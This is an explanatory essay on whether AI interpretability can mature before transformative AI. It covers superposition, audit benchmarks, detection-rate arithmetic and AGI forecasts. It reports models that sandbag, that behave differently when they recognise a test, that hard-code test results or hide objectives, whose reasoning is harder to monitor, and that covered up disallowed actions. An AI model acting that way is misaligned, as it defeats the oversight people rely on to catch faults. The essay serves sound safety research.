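# Whether interpretability can mature before transformative AI

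## The argument that interpretability must mature before powerful AI

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial intelligence model, as distinct from what the model outputs. The field exists because nobody writes down a modern model's behaviour in advance, the way a programmer writes a video game character's lines. Developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start with a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They run huge amounts of text through the network, and after each attempt to predict the next word, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The finished model can summarise a financial report, but its developers cannot look up why it chose one word over another, because the answer lies somewhere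 in numbers that no person picked.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people must learn to interpret AI systems before the systems reach an overwhelming level of power. He builds on a phrase often used by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who was among the first to study the internals of neural networks systematically, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares a developer to someone who chooses a plant's species, waters it and puts up a trellis, but cannot predict its exact shape.

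### Neurons, features and superposition

A network's basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, in many designs only when the total is above zero. The number it passes on for a given input is its activation. Some neurons have an obvious function. Researchers who studied image models in the 2010s found one that fired at cars, and they could see that it combined the output of neurons that respond to wheels in the lower part of the picture with other visual cues.

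More often the meaning lies in a combination of neurons. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model has only three neurons, and their average activations over many passages about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Treated as coordinates, these numbers give a direction, which may be how the model represents "cat". Researchers call a pattern like this a feature when it stands for something a person can name. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer no single definition of a feature that they are confident in, but they treat each feature as having its own direction, W₁, W₂ and so on. On this account, if several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … .

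Features can be oddly specific. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* describes one in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when users asked about famous bridges in San Francisco or about red suspension bridges. When researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to almost any query.

Language models would be much easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers looked, a few neurons did, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche" of different words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons.

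*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which a network stores three colours using only two numbers. Each colour is assigned a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If only green is present, the reading along green's direction is 1, and the readings along red's and blue's are −0.5, which the network can cut to zero. The network can therefore recover any colour that appears alone. But if red and green appear together, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three colours appear, they cancel out. The arrangement works as long as features rarely occur at the same time, a condition that researchers call sparsity.

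Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see whether this would happen on its own. They gave one network two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

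The authors thought it "very unclear" how much of this applies to real networks, and some researchers have since questioned whether superposition makes real models as hard to read as Amodei's account implies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, reports that attempts to avoid superposition by engineering networks with one meaning per neuron have proved difficult, and may stay impractical until developers have orders of magnitude more computing power.

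### Judging a model by its outputs

In a behavioural test, the tester gives the model an input and judges the output without examining the model's internals. For example, the tester might set a task whose grading software is easy to cheat and see whether the model cheats.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may first write that Dallas is in Texas and then answer Austin. A person or a second model can check that text for signs of trouble. Since the text is an output, reading it is still a behavioural test.

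A model can also take the step through Texas without writing it down. Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the Dallas question through a model's activations and found that a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" led to "Austin". Someone who reads only the written reasoning would miss a step that the model takes only internally.

### A forecast, a goal and a deadline

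Amodei's essay contains a forecast and a goal, and they differ in who is to deliver, how much and when.

Amodei sees a realistic path for interpretability to become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", which he calls a true "MRI for AI". In April 2025, he wrote that, given the field's trajectory at the time, he "would bet strongly" that interpretability as a whole would get there within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The scan would have a high probability of catching a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, use further training to treat the problems they found, and scan it again to check progress.

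Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a weaker goal than the MRI that Amodei describes, since a method can find most problems and still miss serious ones. Amodei gives no probability of success, and he does not say what counts as a problem, how many are "most", or whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a substantial shift since then in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, from the long-term project of fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months.

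Amodei wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, the MRI would arrive three to nine years later by his own estimates, and only the Anthropic goal has a target date close to when those systems would appear.

Several press accounts blurred the difference between Anthropic's 2027 goal and Amodei's estimate that an MRI-like scan for AI was 5 to 10 years away. ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* put the scan and 2027 in its headline and left out the longer estimate. ZME Science's *We Don't Know How AI Works* also reported the scan and the 2027 goal without the longer estimate. Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) gave both figures, but only the nearer one is in the headline. A reader of the headlines would conclude that Amodei expected the scan to be ready by 2027, when his main worry in the essay is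 that it may not be ready in time.

Interpretability research would still have value if it matured too late. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but says it is "not an all-or-nothing matter". He argues that every advance makes it somewhat easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems, and so raises the chance that the arrival of very powerful AI goes well. On this view, a tool that catches a third of the faults in 2027 would be worth having even if one that catches nearly all of them takes until 2035.

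### The argument in five premises

Amodei does not lay out his case as a list, but it comes down to five claims, and his critics attack different ones.

1. **Very powerful AI will be dangerous if nobody understands how it works.** Amodei's main fear is that training could produce, without anyone intending it, a model with the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. He also worries about misuse: developers cannot reliably stop a model from giving out dangerous knowledge if they cannot tell what knowledge it has. In April 2025 he conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings, and he blamed this partly on the opacity itself, since researchers could not catch a model in the act. By December 2026 Lindsey could point to actual incidents, in which Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and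 systems and had attempted to cover up disallowed actions. Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, disputes the premise. He warned in an interview with VentureBeat, in *The interpretable AI playbook*, against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system whose internals they do not fully understand. For most technologies, he argues, what matters is reliable performance under real conditions.

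2. **Behavioural tests cannot settle whether a model deceives.** Amodei compares them to asking a man whether he is a terrorist: his answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Faults that involve no deceit can slip through too. Goodfire, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, recalls the ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered users to an extreme degree, a fault that OpenAI learned of from user reports, after its own pre-release testing. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the example.) A further difficulty is that a model may behave better when its activations register the situation as a test. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from activations, and found such recognition 8 to 17 per cent of the time, as Astral Codex Ten relates. It took a look inside the model to find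 that out. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company lists among the limits of its own safety case that this awareness may be more common than it believes. Written reasoning may also be losing value as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kapoor puts more trust in outside checks than Amodei does, but in the VentureBeat interview he does not claim that they can rule out deception. This premise looks stronger than it did in 2025.

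3. **Interpretability could settle it.** The reasoning here is that internals give an independent check. Training rewards a model for its outputs, and may therefore teach it to look well-behaved, whereas nobody has trained its internals to look like anything. Amodei likens interpretability to the hidden questions on an exam, and he warns developers against training a model on what the scans show, because the scans would then lose their independence. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the premise. In their view mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's parts and the steps they carry out, has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, because its founding assumption is wrong. Kapoor's objection is milder. He values interpretability but calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient"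 for safe behaviour, and he notes that many of the most effective techniques, such as filtering a model's responses, do not involve opening the model at all.

4. **Interpretability is behind.** Amodei's own numbers make the point. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he believes that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so the catalogue covered perhaps 3 per cent at best. Of the circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a step such as the one from Dallas to Texas, researchers had traced a small number by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions. Hendrycks and Hiscott have no quarrel with this premise; they rate the field's progress lower than he does.

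5. **More effort or more time could close the gap.** For effort, Amodei asks other companies, universities and neuroscientists to take up the work, and governments to require that developers disclose how they use interpretability before a release. For time, he looks to export controls on chips to China, which might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two to spend on safety. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about the founding assumption, extra effort of the same kind would not help. As for time, Amodei himself doubted in 2025 that companies would ever slow down, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He changed his mind. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. He believed that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and The Indian Express,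 in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, lists interpretability among the things he wanted the time for. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again counted how well people can look inside a model among the things that decide whether they lose control of it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. His estimate covers the whole problem of aligning superintelligent AI, of which interpretability is one part.

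## What a mature interpretability would have to do

Whether an extra year or two would be enough depends on what interpretability has to deliver. The lowest level of maturity is useful evidence, where a tool adds something to what behavioural tests show. For example, a feature might make an auditor suspicious and prompt the right question, even if nobody knows how often the tool fails. The next level is reliable detection, where a tool finds most problems of a stated kind and its users know how often it misses one. The most demanding level is assurance, where the evidence that a problem is absent is strong enough for someone to act on it.

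Anthropic's goal for 2027 is reliable detection. The "MRI" that Amodei describes is also reliable detection, but it would miss fewer problems, cover a wider range of them and work on more advanced models. His intended use for it comes close to assurance, because he thinks such scans are likely to become a formal part of how developers test and release their most capable models. A developer who releases a model because its scan came back clean is relying on the scan to show that there is no problem, and a tool that is good at raising suspicions may be poor at supporting that decision.

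### Problems, "most" and "reliably"

To check whether anyone has met the 2027 goal, auditors would first need a list of problems, drawn up before testing starts. Amodei's list for the scan is open-ended. It includes lying, power-seeking and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), and ends with "much more". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a list that is easier to test, with 14 behaviours trained into copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, for auditors to find. Some are mild, such as flattery or a tone that gets peppier as the conversation goes on. Others could do real damage, such as quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or, when a programming task is impossible, writing the expected test results into the code and presenting this as a solution. Unlike Amodei's list, it doesn't include power-seeking or jailbreaks.

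Even with a list, "most" is ambiguous. A tool that finds eight of the 14 behaviours has found most of them, but the six it misses might include the secret loyalty. A separate score for each kind of problem would show gaps that a single average hides.

Showing that a tool works reliably requires two numbers for each kind of problem: the miss rate, which is the share of affected models that it passes as clean, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models that it flags. Measuring them takes a blind audit, in which the searchers do not know what is hidden where. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Some sandbagged, meaning that they did worse on certain tests than they could, and the others were decoys, which performed normally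 but could have odd habits such as switching languages or using many double negatives. To win outright, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to every decoy, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. In the first phase of the main game, it wrongly accused all three decoys. AuditBench cannot measure how often a tool would accuse a clean model, because each of its 56 models hides something and its automated auditor gets ten guesses per model.

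Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Even if the blue team had caught all four sandbaggers in the practice and main games, the true detection rate could still have been as low as 47 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that a tool catches at least 95 per cent of cases, auditors would need 59 successes in a row, and another 59 for every other kind of problem on the list.

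The last requirement is to compare interpretability tools with behavioural tests alone. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 faulty models and an interpretability tool catches 70. If the 70 are all among the 80, the tool adds nothing. If its misses are independent of those of the tests, the two together miss only six. Sheshadri and colleagues build this comparison into their benchmark. They run an auditor that can only chat with the model, then give it one extra tool at a time and see whether it does better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that many papers leave out such comparisons.

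### What a scan result is worth

A made-up example shows why both error rates matter. Suppose that 1 per cent of models hide a harmful objective, and that a scan catches 95 per cent of these and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 models, 100 hide the objective. The scan flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless models, so only about 16 per cent of its 590 alarms are correct. A clean result is much more trustworthy. Only 5 of the 9,410 models that pass are dangerous, so passing the scan lowers the chance that a model hides the objective from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

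In general, if π is the share of models with the problem, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the risk that remains after a clean scan is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

| Share with the problem | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right | Risk after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1.3% |

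If the scan catches only half of the deceptive models, a clean result leaves about half of the original risk. The false-alarm rate hardly affects the value of a clean result, but it determines how much work the alarms create. A developer who scans for 14 kinds of problem, each with an independent 5 per cent false-alarm rate, will get at least one false alarm on about half of the models that have none of these problems.

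Nobody knows the true value in the first column. For a single new model, it is a judgement about how likely the problem is, not a frequency. The same clean scan will leave someone who starts at 1 per cent far less worried than someone who starts at 20 per cent.

Auditors can at least try to measure the detection rate, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows why it matters. Suppose a system has C cases of good behaviour and U unnoticed failures, and an audit uncovers X of those failures. If the auditors simply add these to the record, they calculate the share of good behaviour as C/(C + X), which is never lower than the true share, C/(C + U). If they know that they catch a fraction p of the failures, they can correct for the ones they missed by replacing X with X/p. With 900 good cases, 100 hidden failures and a p of one half, the uncorrected share is about 95 per cent and the corrected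 share is the true 90. If p is unknown, the auditors know only that the true share is no higher than about 95 per cent. If p falls as systems grow, which the paper considers plausible for behaviour that training has selected to evade audits, the audited share can stay flat while the true share falls towards zero. A detection rate measured on earlier models may therefore be of little use for newer ones.

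### Planted problems and natural ones

Auditors can count the problems they missed only if they know which problems were there, so nearly all auditing tests use problems that researchers planted. But planted problems may be easier or harder to find than problems that arise by accident in training.

AuditBench illustrates how much the method of planting a hidden behaviour affects whether an auditor finds it. Its creators trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations showing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The 14 behaviours were the same for every combination of methods, but the auditor's success rate, averaged over all the tools, ranged from 51 per cent on the easiest combination to 22 per cent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which combination, if any, resembles a future frontier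 model. They suspect that all of them may be too easy to audit, because brief extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that arises naturally may be spread more widely.

Taylor and colleagues think their test could make sandbagging look either harder or easier to catch than it would be in practice. Their red team trained models directly to sandbag, so the models never had to reason about it, and an auditor could not catch them by reading their written reasoning. A model that came to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch in that respect, but it might also adapt to the auditor's attempts to draw out its full ability, which the planted sandbaggers could not do.

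One partial check would be to run the tools blind on saved copies of models whose faults were discovered after release, such as the over-flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. This would test the tools on natural faults, but only those that people found by other means, and the miss rate that matters most is for faults that nobody has noticed.

### Finding a problem, explaining it and ruling it out

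An auditor can often act on a problem without knowing how it works, but explaining it takes more work. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a probe indicates that a model is reasoning deceptively. To rule out a false alarm, researchers must alter the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes. To learn why the model deceives, they would have to trace its computation.

Explanations can also look finished when they are not, even when researchers carefully study tiny networks. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 explanation of how small networks learned to carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A 2025 paper showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that included them.

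Ruling a problem out is the hardest task. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence", and they list proof of absence among the jobs for which mechanistic analysis is most needed, though they do not claim that it can do this yet. If researchers have examined 30 per cent of a model's computations and found no deception circuit, there may still be one in the other 70 per cent. Many tools also analyse a second network, trained to reproduce the original's activations in a more readable form. The second network may compute those activations differently, so a circuit that is missing from it may still exist in the original. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state their coverage and word the result narrowly. A report might say that nobody found a deception circuit among the top 10 per cent of connections by estimated importance, rather than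 that the model has none.

### Standards for judging an explanation

Interpretability research has no shared standard for evaluation. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge some methods by how accurately they reconstruct activations and others by how well they reproduce a behaviour, and that many papers report hand-picked examples. They propose testing every claim on five dimensions.

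| Dimension | What it asks | One proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Does the importance assigned to a component match its real effect? | Correlation between the assigned scores and the effects of altering the components |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which altering the identified components makes a real difference |
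| Stability | Does the same explanation come back when irrelevant details change? | Overlap between the features found in runs with different random starting points |
| Causal validity | Do the identified components actually produce the behaviour? | Scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help a person? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs |

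A numerical example shows how the causal tests work. Suppose a model performs a task correctly 80 per cent of the time, and researchers believe a certain circuit is responsible. If they overwrite the circuit's activations with neutral values and accuracy drops to 20 per cent, the necessity score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. If they instead overwrite everything except the circuit and accuracy is 60 per cent, the sufficiency score is 60/80, also 0.75. For specificity, they check that overwriting the circuit has little effect on unrelated behaviours. Real circuits rarely do well on every test. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

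The survey also recommends that researchers fix the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success in advance, compare against simple methods, repeat the analysis with different settings, and report all five dimensions along with the failures. Barez and colleagues admit that the pass marks would be somewhat arbitrary and that the full set of tests, especially those with human subjects, may cost too much for large studies.

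These standards would make explanations more trustworthy, but they do not measure how good an audit is. An account of one circuit could score well on all five dimensions while missing a harmful objective elsewhere in the network. The survey's advice on choosing methods reflects this difference, giving priority in audits to recall (the share of real problems found) and to testing on real cases.

### What behavioural evidence can support

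Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI laws and policies increasingly rely on assurance-level claims, while the evidence comes almost entirely from behavioural tests. They accept that such tests are good at showing that a model has a capability, or at putting limits on measurable faults such as bias. They object to using them to show that something is absent, especially hidden objectives or deception. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model that never had one. In the scan example, this is a test that deceptive and harmless models pass equally often, so the risk after a pass is still 1 per cent.

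The argument holds for a model that hides perfectly, but real models may make mistakes. If behavioural tests caught even 30 per cent of deceptive models and raised no false alarms, passing them would lower the probability that a model is deceptive from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A pass is then some evidence, though weak, that a model is not deceptive. Its strength depends on how well models can hide, which is hard to measure because the tests miss models that hide successfully.

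Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if outsiders cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and compared the model access each one seems to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. Each of the 21 had at least one claim for which the two did not match. Evaluators mostly see outputs and documents, and only occasionally activations.

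This part of the paper is less secure than the logical argument. By the paper's own account, SB-53 requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to give notice of critical incidents within 15 days. The claim that the law presumes the absence of hidden objectives is the paper's interpretation. The paper checks only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text. It also concedes that the gap may be partly deliberate, since regulators in other fields often settle for a well-documented process when nobody can verify the outcome. Amodei raised a related concern in 2025, when he opposed compulsory scans because it was not yet clear what a law should require.

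Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports one specific claim with evidence from inside the model, and an independent laboratory tries to reproduce that evidence on secure hardware. The evidence would come from a probe, an experiment that disables the components thought to be responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance. The probe, for example, would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 95 per cent of the time. The laboratory would publish the result even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and some of the smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set of tests is not yet feasible for the largest models.

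The trial would not settle the question that motivates it. Seth and Sankarapu's example of a suitable claim is that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, which a laboratory can test on a fixed set of prompts. Nobody has a comparable set of prompts for "this model has no hidden objective". An AUROC also doesn't give the miss rate, which depends on where the developer sets the threshold for an alarm. When problems are rare, that choice also decides how many alarms are false. The strongest objection to the proposal, according to Seth and Sankarapu, is that it might replace fragile behavioural assurance with fragile assurance that looks more impressive. To guard against this, they require three sources of evidence to agree. If outside laboratories still cannot reproduce the results, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

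## What transformative capability means and when it might arrive

Whether interpretability matures in time also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Transformative capability means that AI can do most of the work of skilled human researchers and that this causes change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The ability could arrive years before the change. Forecasters differ on which of the two to forecast and on how much ability is enough.

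### Where people draw the finishing line

Some forecasters define transformative capability by AI's effects. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance to the level of electricity, 24 per cent to the level of agriculture, and 11 per cent to the top level, which stands for the rise of humans.

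Economic effects make a poor deadline for interpretability because they lag behind the AI systems that cause them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected over the previous 18 months, while large effects on GDP and employment had yet to appear. Developers need to know whether a model is deceptive when they start using it, long before its effects appear in economic statistics.

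Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" sets a threshold based on ability. He expects such systems to be central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy, but his interpretability essay offers no test for when one exists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most common name for human-level AI. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

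The automation of AI research is a narrower threshold, and probably the most important one for whether interpretability matures in time, since AI that does AI research could speed up every later advance. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concerns a more demanding milestone, recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The company writes, "We are not there yet". In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) consider the handover of AI research complete only when AI agents also choose the research directions and approve releases, with no human involved. A company could have AI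 capable of this and still not allow it, so the date of a full handover depends partly on the company's decision.

Surveys of experts usually use stricter definitions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which is AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

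### How far the date moves

The earliest date below comes from the October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The AI Impacts figures come from a December 2024 survey that the group published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Finishing line | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large, top-tier research teams | "Plausible, as soon as early 2027" | Anthropic |
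| AI companies hand all AI research over to AI agents | 2027 to 2028, on the companies' own expectations | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) | AI Futures Project |
| AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 (Hassabis) | Free Press Journal |
| AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 among experts, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
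| AI does every task better and more cheaply | 50 per cent chance by 2042 | Portfolio |
| Machines could do every occupation | 50 per cent chance by 2098 | Portfolio |

Anthropic's "as soon as" marks the early end of a range, and dramatic acceleration is a lower bar than full automation. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them. Its forecasters also disagree. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's summer update, Brendan Halstead gave it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. Prediction markets and models based on computing power fall between these forecasts and the surveys, with central estimates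 for AGI in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

The researchers' answers in the last two rows of the table are 56 years apart. This is strange because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey report does not fully explain the gap, but suggests that definitions and wording play a part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the two dates from the previous round, in 2023, as 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions, changes the statistical method and gets a median of 2073. Much of the spread therefore comes from how people ask the question rather than from disagreement about the technology.

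Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In October 2026, 22 per cent of 103 researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Their definition required only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Some forecasts give no definition. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, predicts "AGI 2027" without one, which makes the prediction hard to grade.

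### How much the forecasts are worth

Recent events favour the shorter forecasts, with some caveats. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the result still awaits formal validation. By his scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The survey's sample may partly explain the researchers' slower forecasts. Only about 10 per cent of invited researchers replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names.

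However, someone can predict benchmarks accurately and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, and a crucial reason is that Erdil thinks benchmarks reveal less about how close it is.

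This dispute applies to the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 80 per cent success, the longest was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and 3 hours 6 minutes after METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and gave 2030 as the median date for eight hours. If horizons double every four months, the rate Pistillo and colleagues give for AI capabilities generally, they would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

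Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs few new ideas. For a 90 per cent success rate, it predicts tasks that would take people hours or days. The AI Futures Project concedes that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough.

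For that reason, the group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time, the model gives early 2030.

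### The arithmetic of the race

On the dates in Amodei's essay, interpretability would mature too late. He thought powerful AI possible "as soon as" 2026 or 2027, and the interpretability "MRI" would arrive three to nine years after that. If democratic countries had a two-year lead and spent all of it waiting for interpretability, they would still be one to seven years short. Amodei nonetheless argues that a lead of one or two years could decide whether the "MRI" essentially works when transformative capability arrives. This can be true only if powerful AI arrives later than his earliest dates, as the words "as soon as" allow, or if the "MRI" arrives sooner than he expects.

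Since both dates are uncertain, it makes more sense to ask how likely interpretability is to come first. The following figures are invented to show how the answer depends on the forecasts. Suppose the scan is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2030 to 2035, and capability is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2028, 2030 or 2034, in line with the shorter forecasts. If capability arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2030, interpretability cannot come first, because a tie in 2030 does not count. If capability arrives in 2034, interpretability comes first if the scan is ready by 2033, which has a probability of 4/6. The overall probability is therefore ¼ × 4/6, or about 17 per cent.

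Suppose instead that capability is equally likely to arrive in 2034, 2042, 2050 or 2060, which is closer to the survey forecasts. Interpretability is then certain to mature first in the last three cases and has the same four-in-six chance in the first, or about 92 per cent overall. Someone could move from one answer to the other without changing their view of interpretability.

Delaying transformative capability helps most under the short forecasts. A one-year delay raises the chance that interpretability comes first from 17 to 25 per cent, and a two-year delay raises it to 33. Under the long forecasts, there is little left to gain. Speeding up interpretability by the same number of years has the same effect. A lower target for interpretability helps more. If developers could reliably detect most problems in 2027, as Anthropic hopes, they would reach that target before transformative capability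 arrives in three of the four short cases, though with a weaker tool than the MRI.

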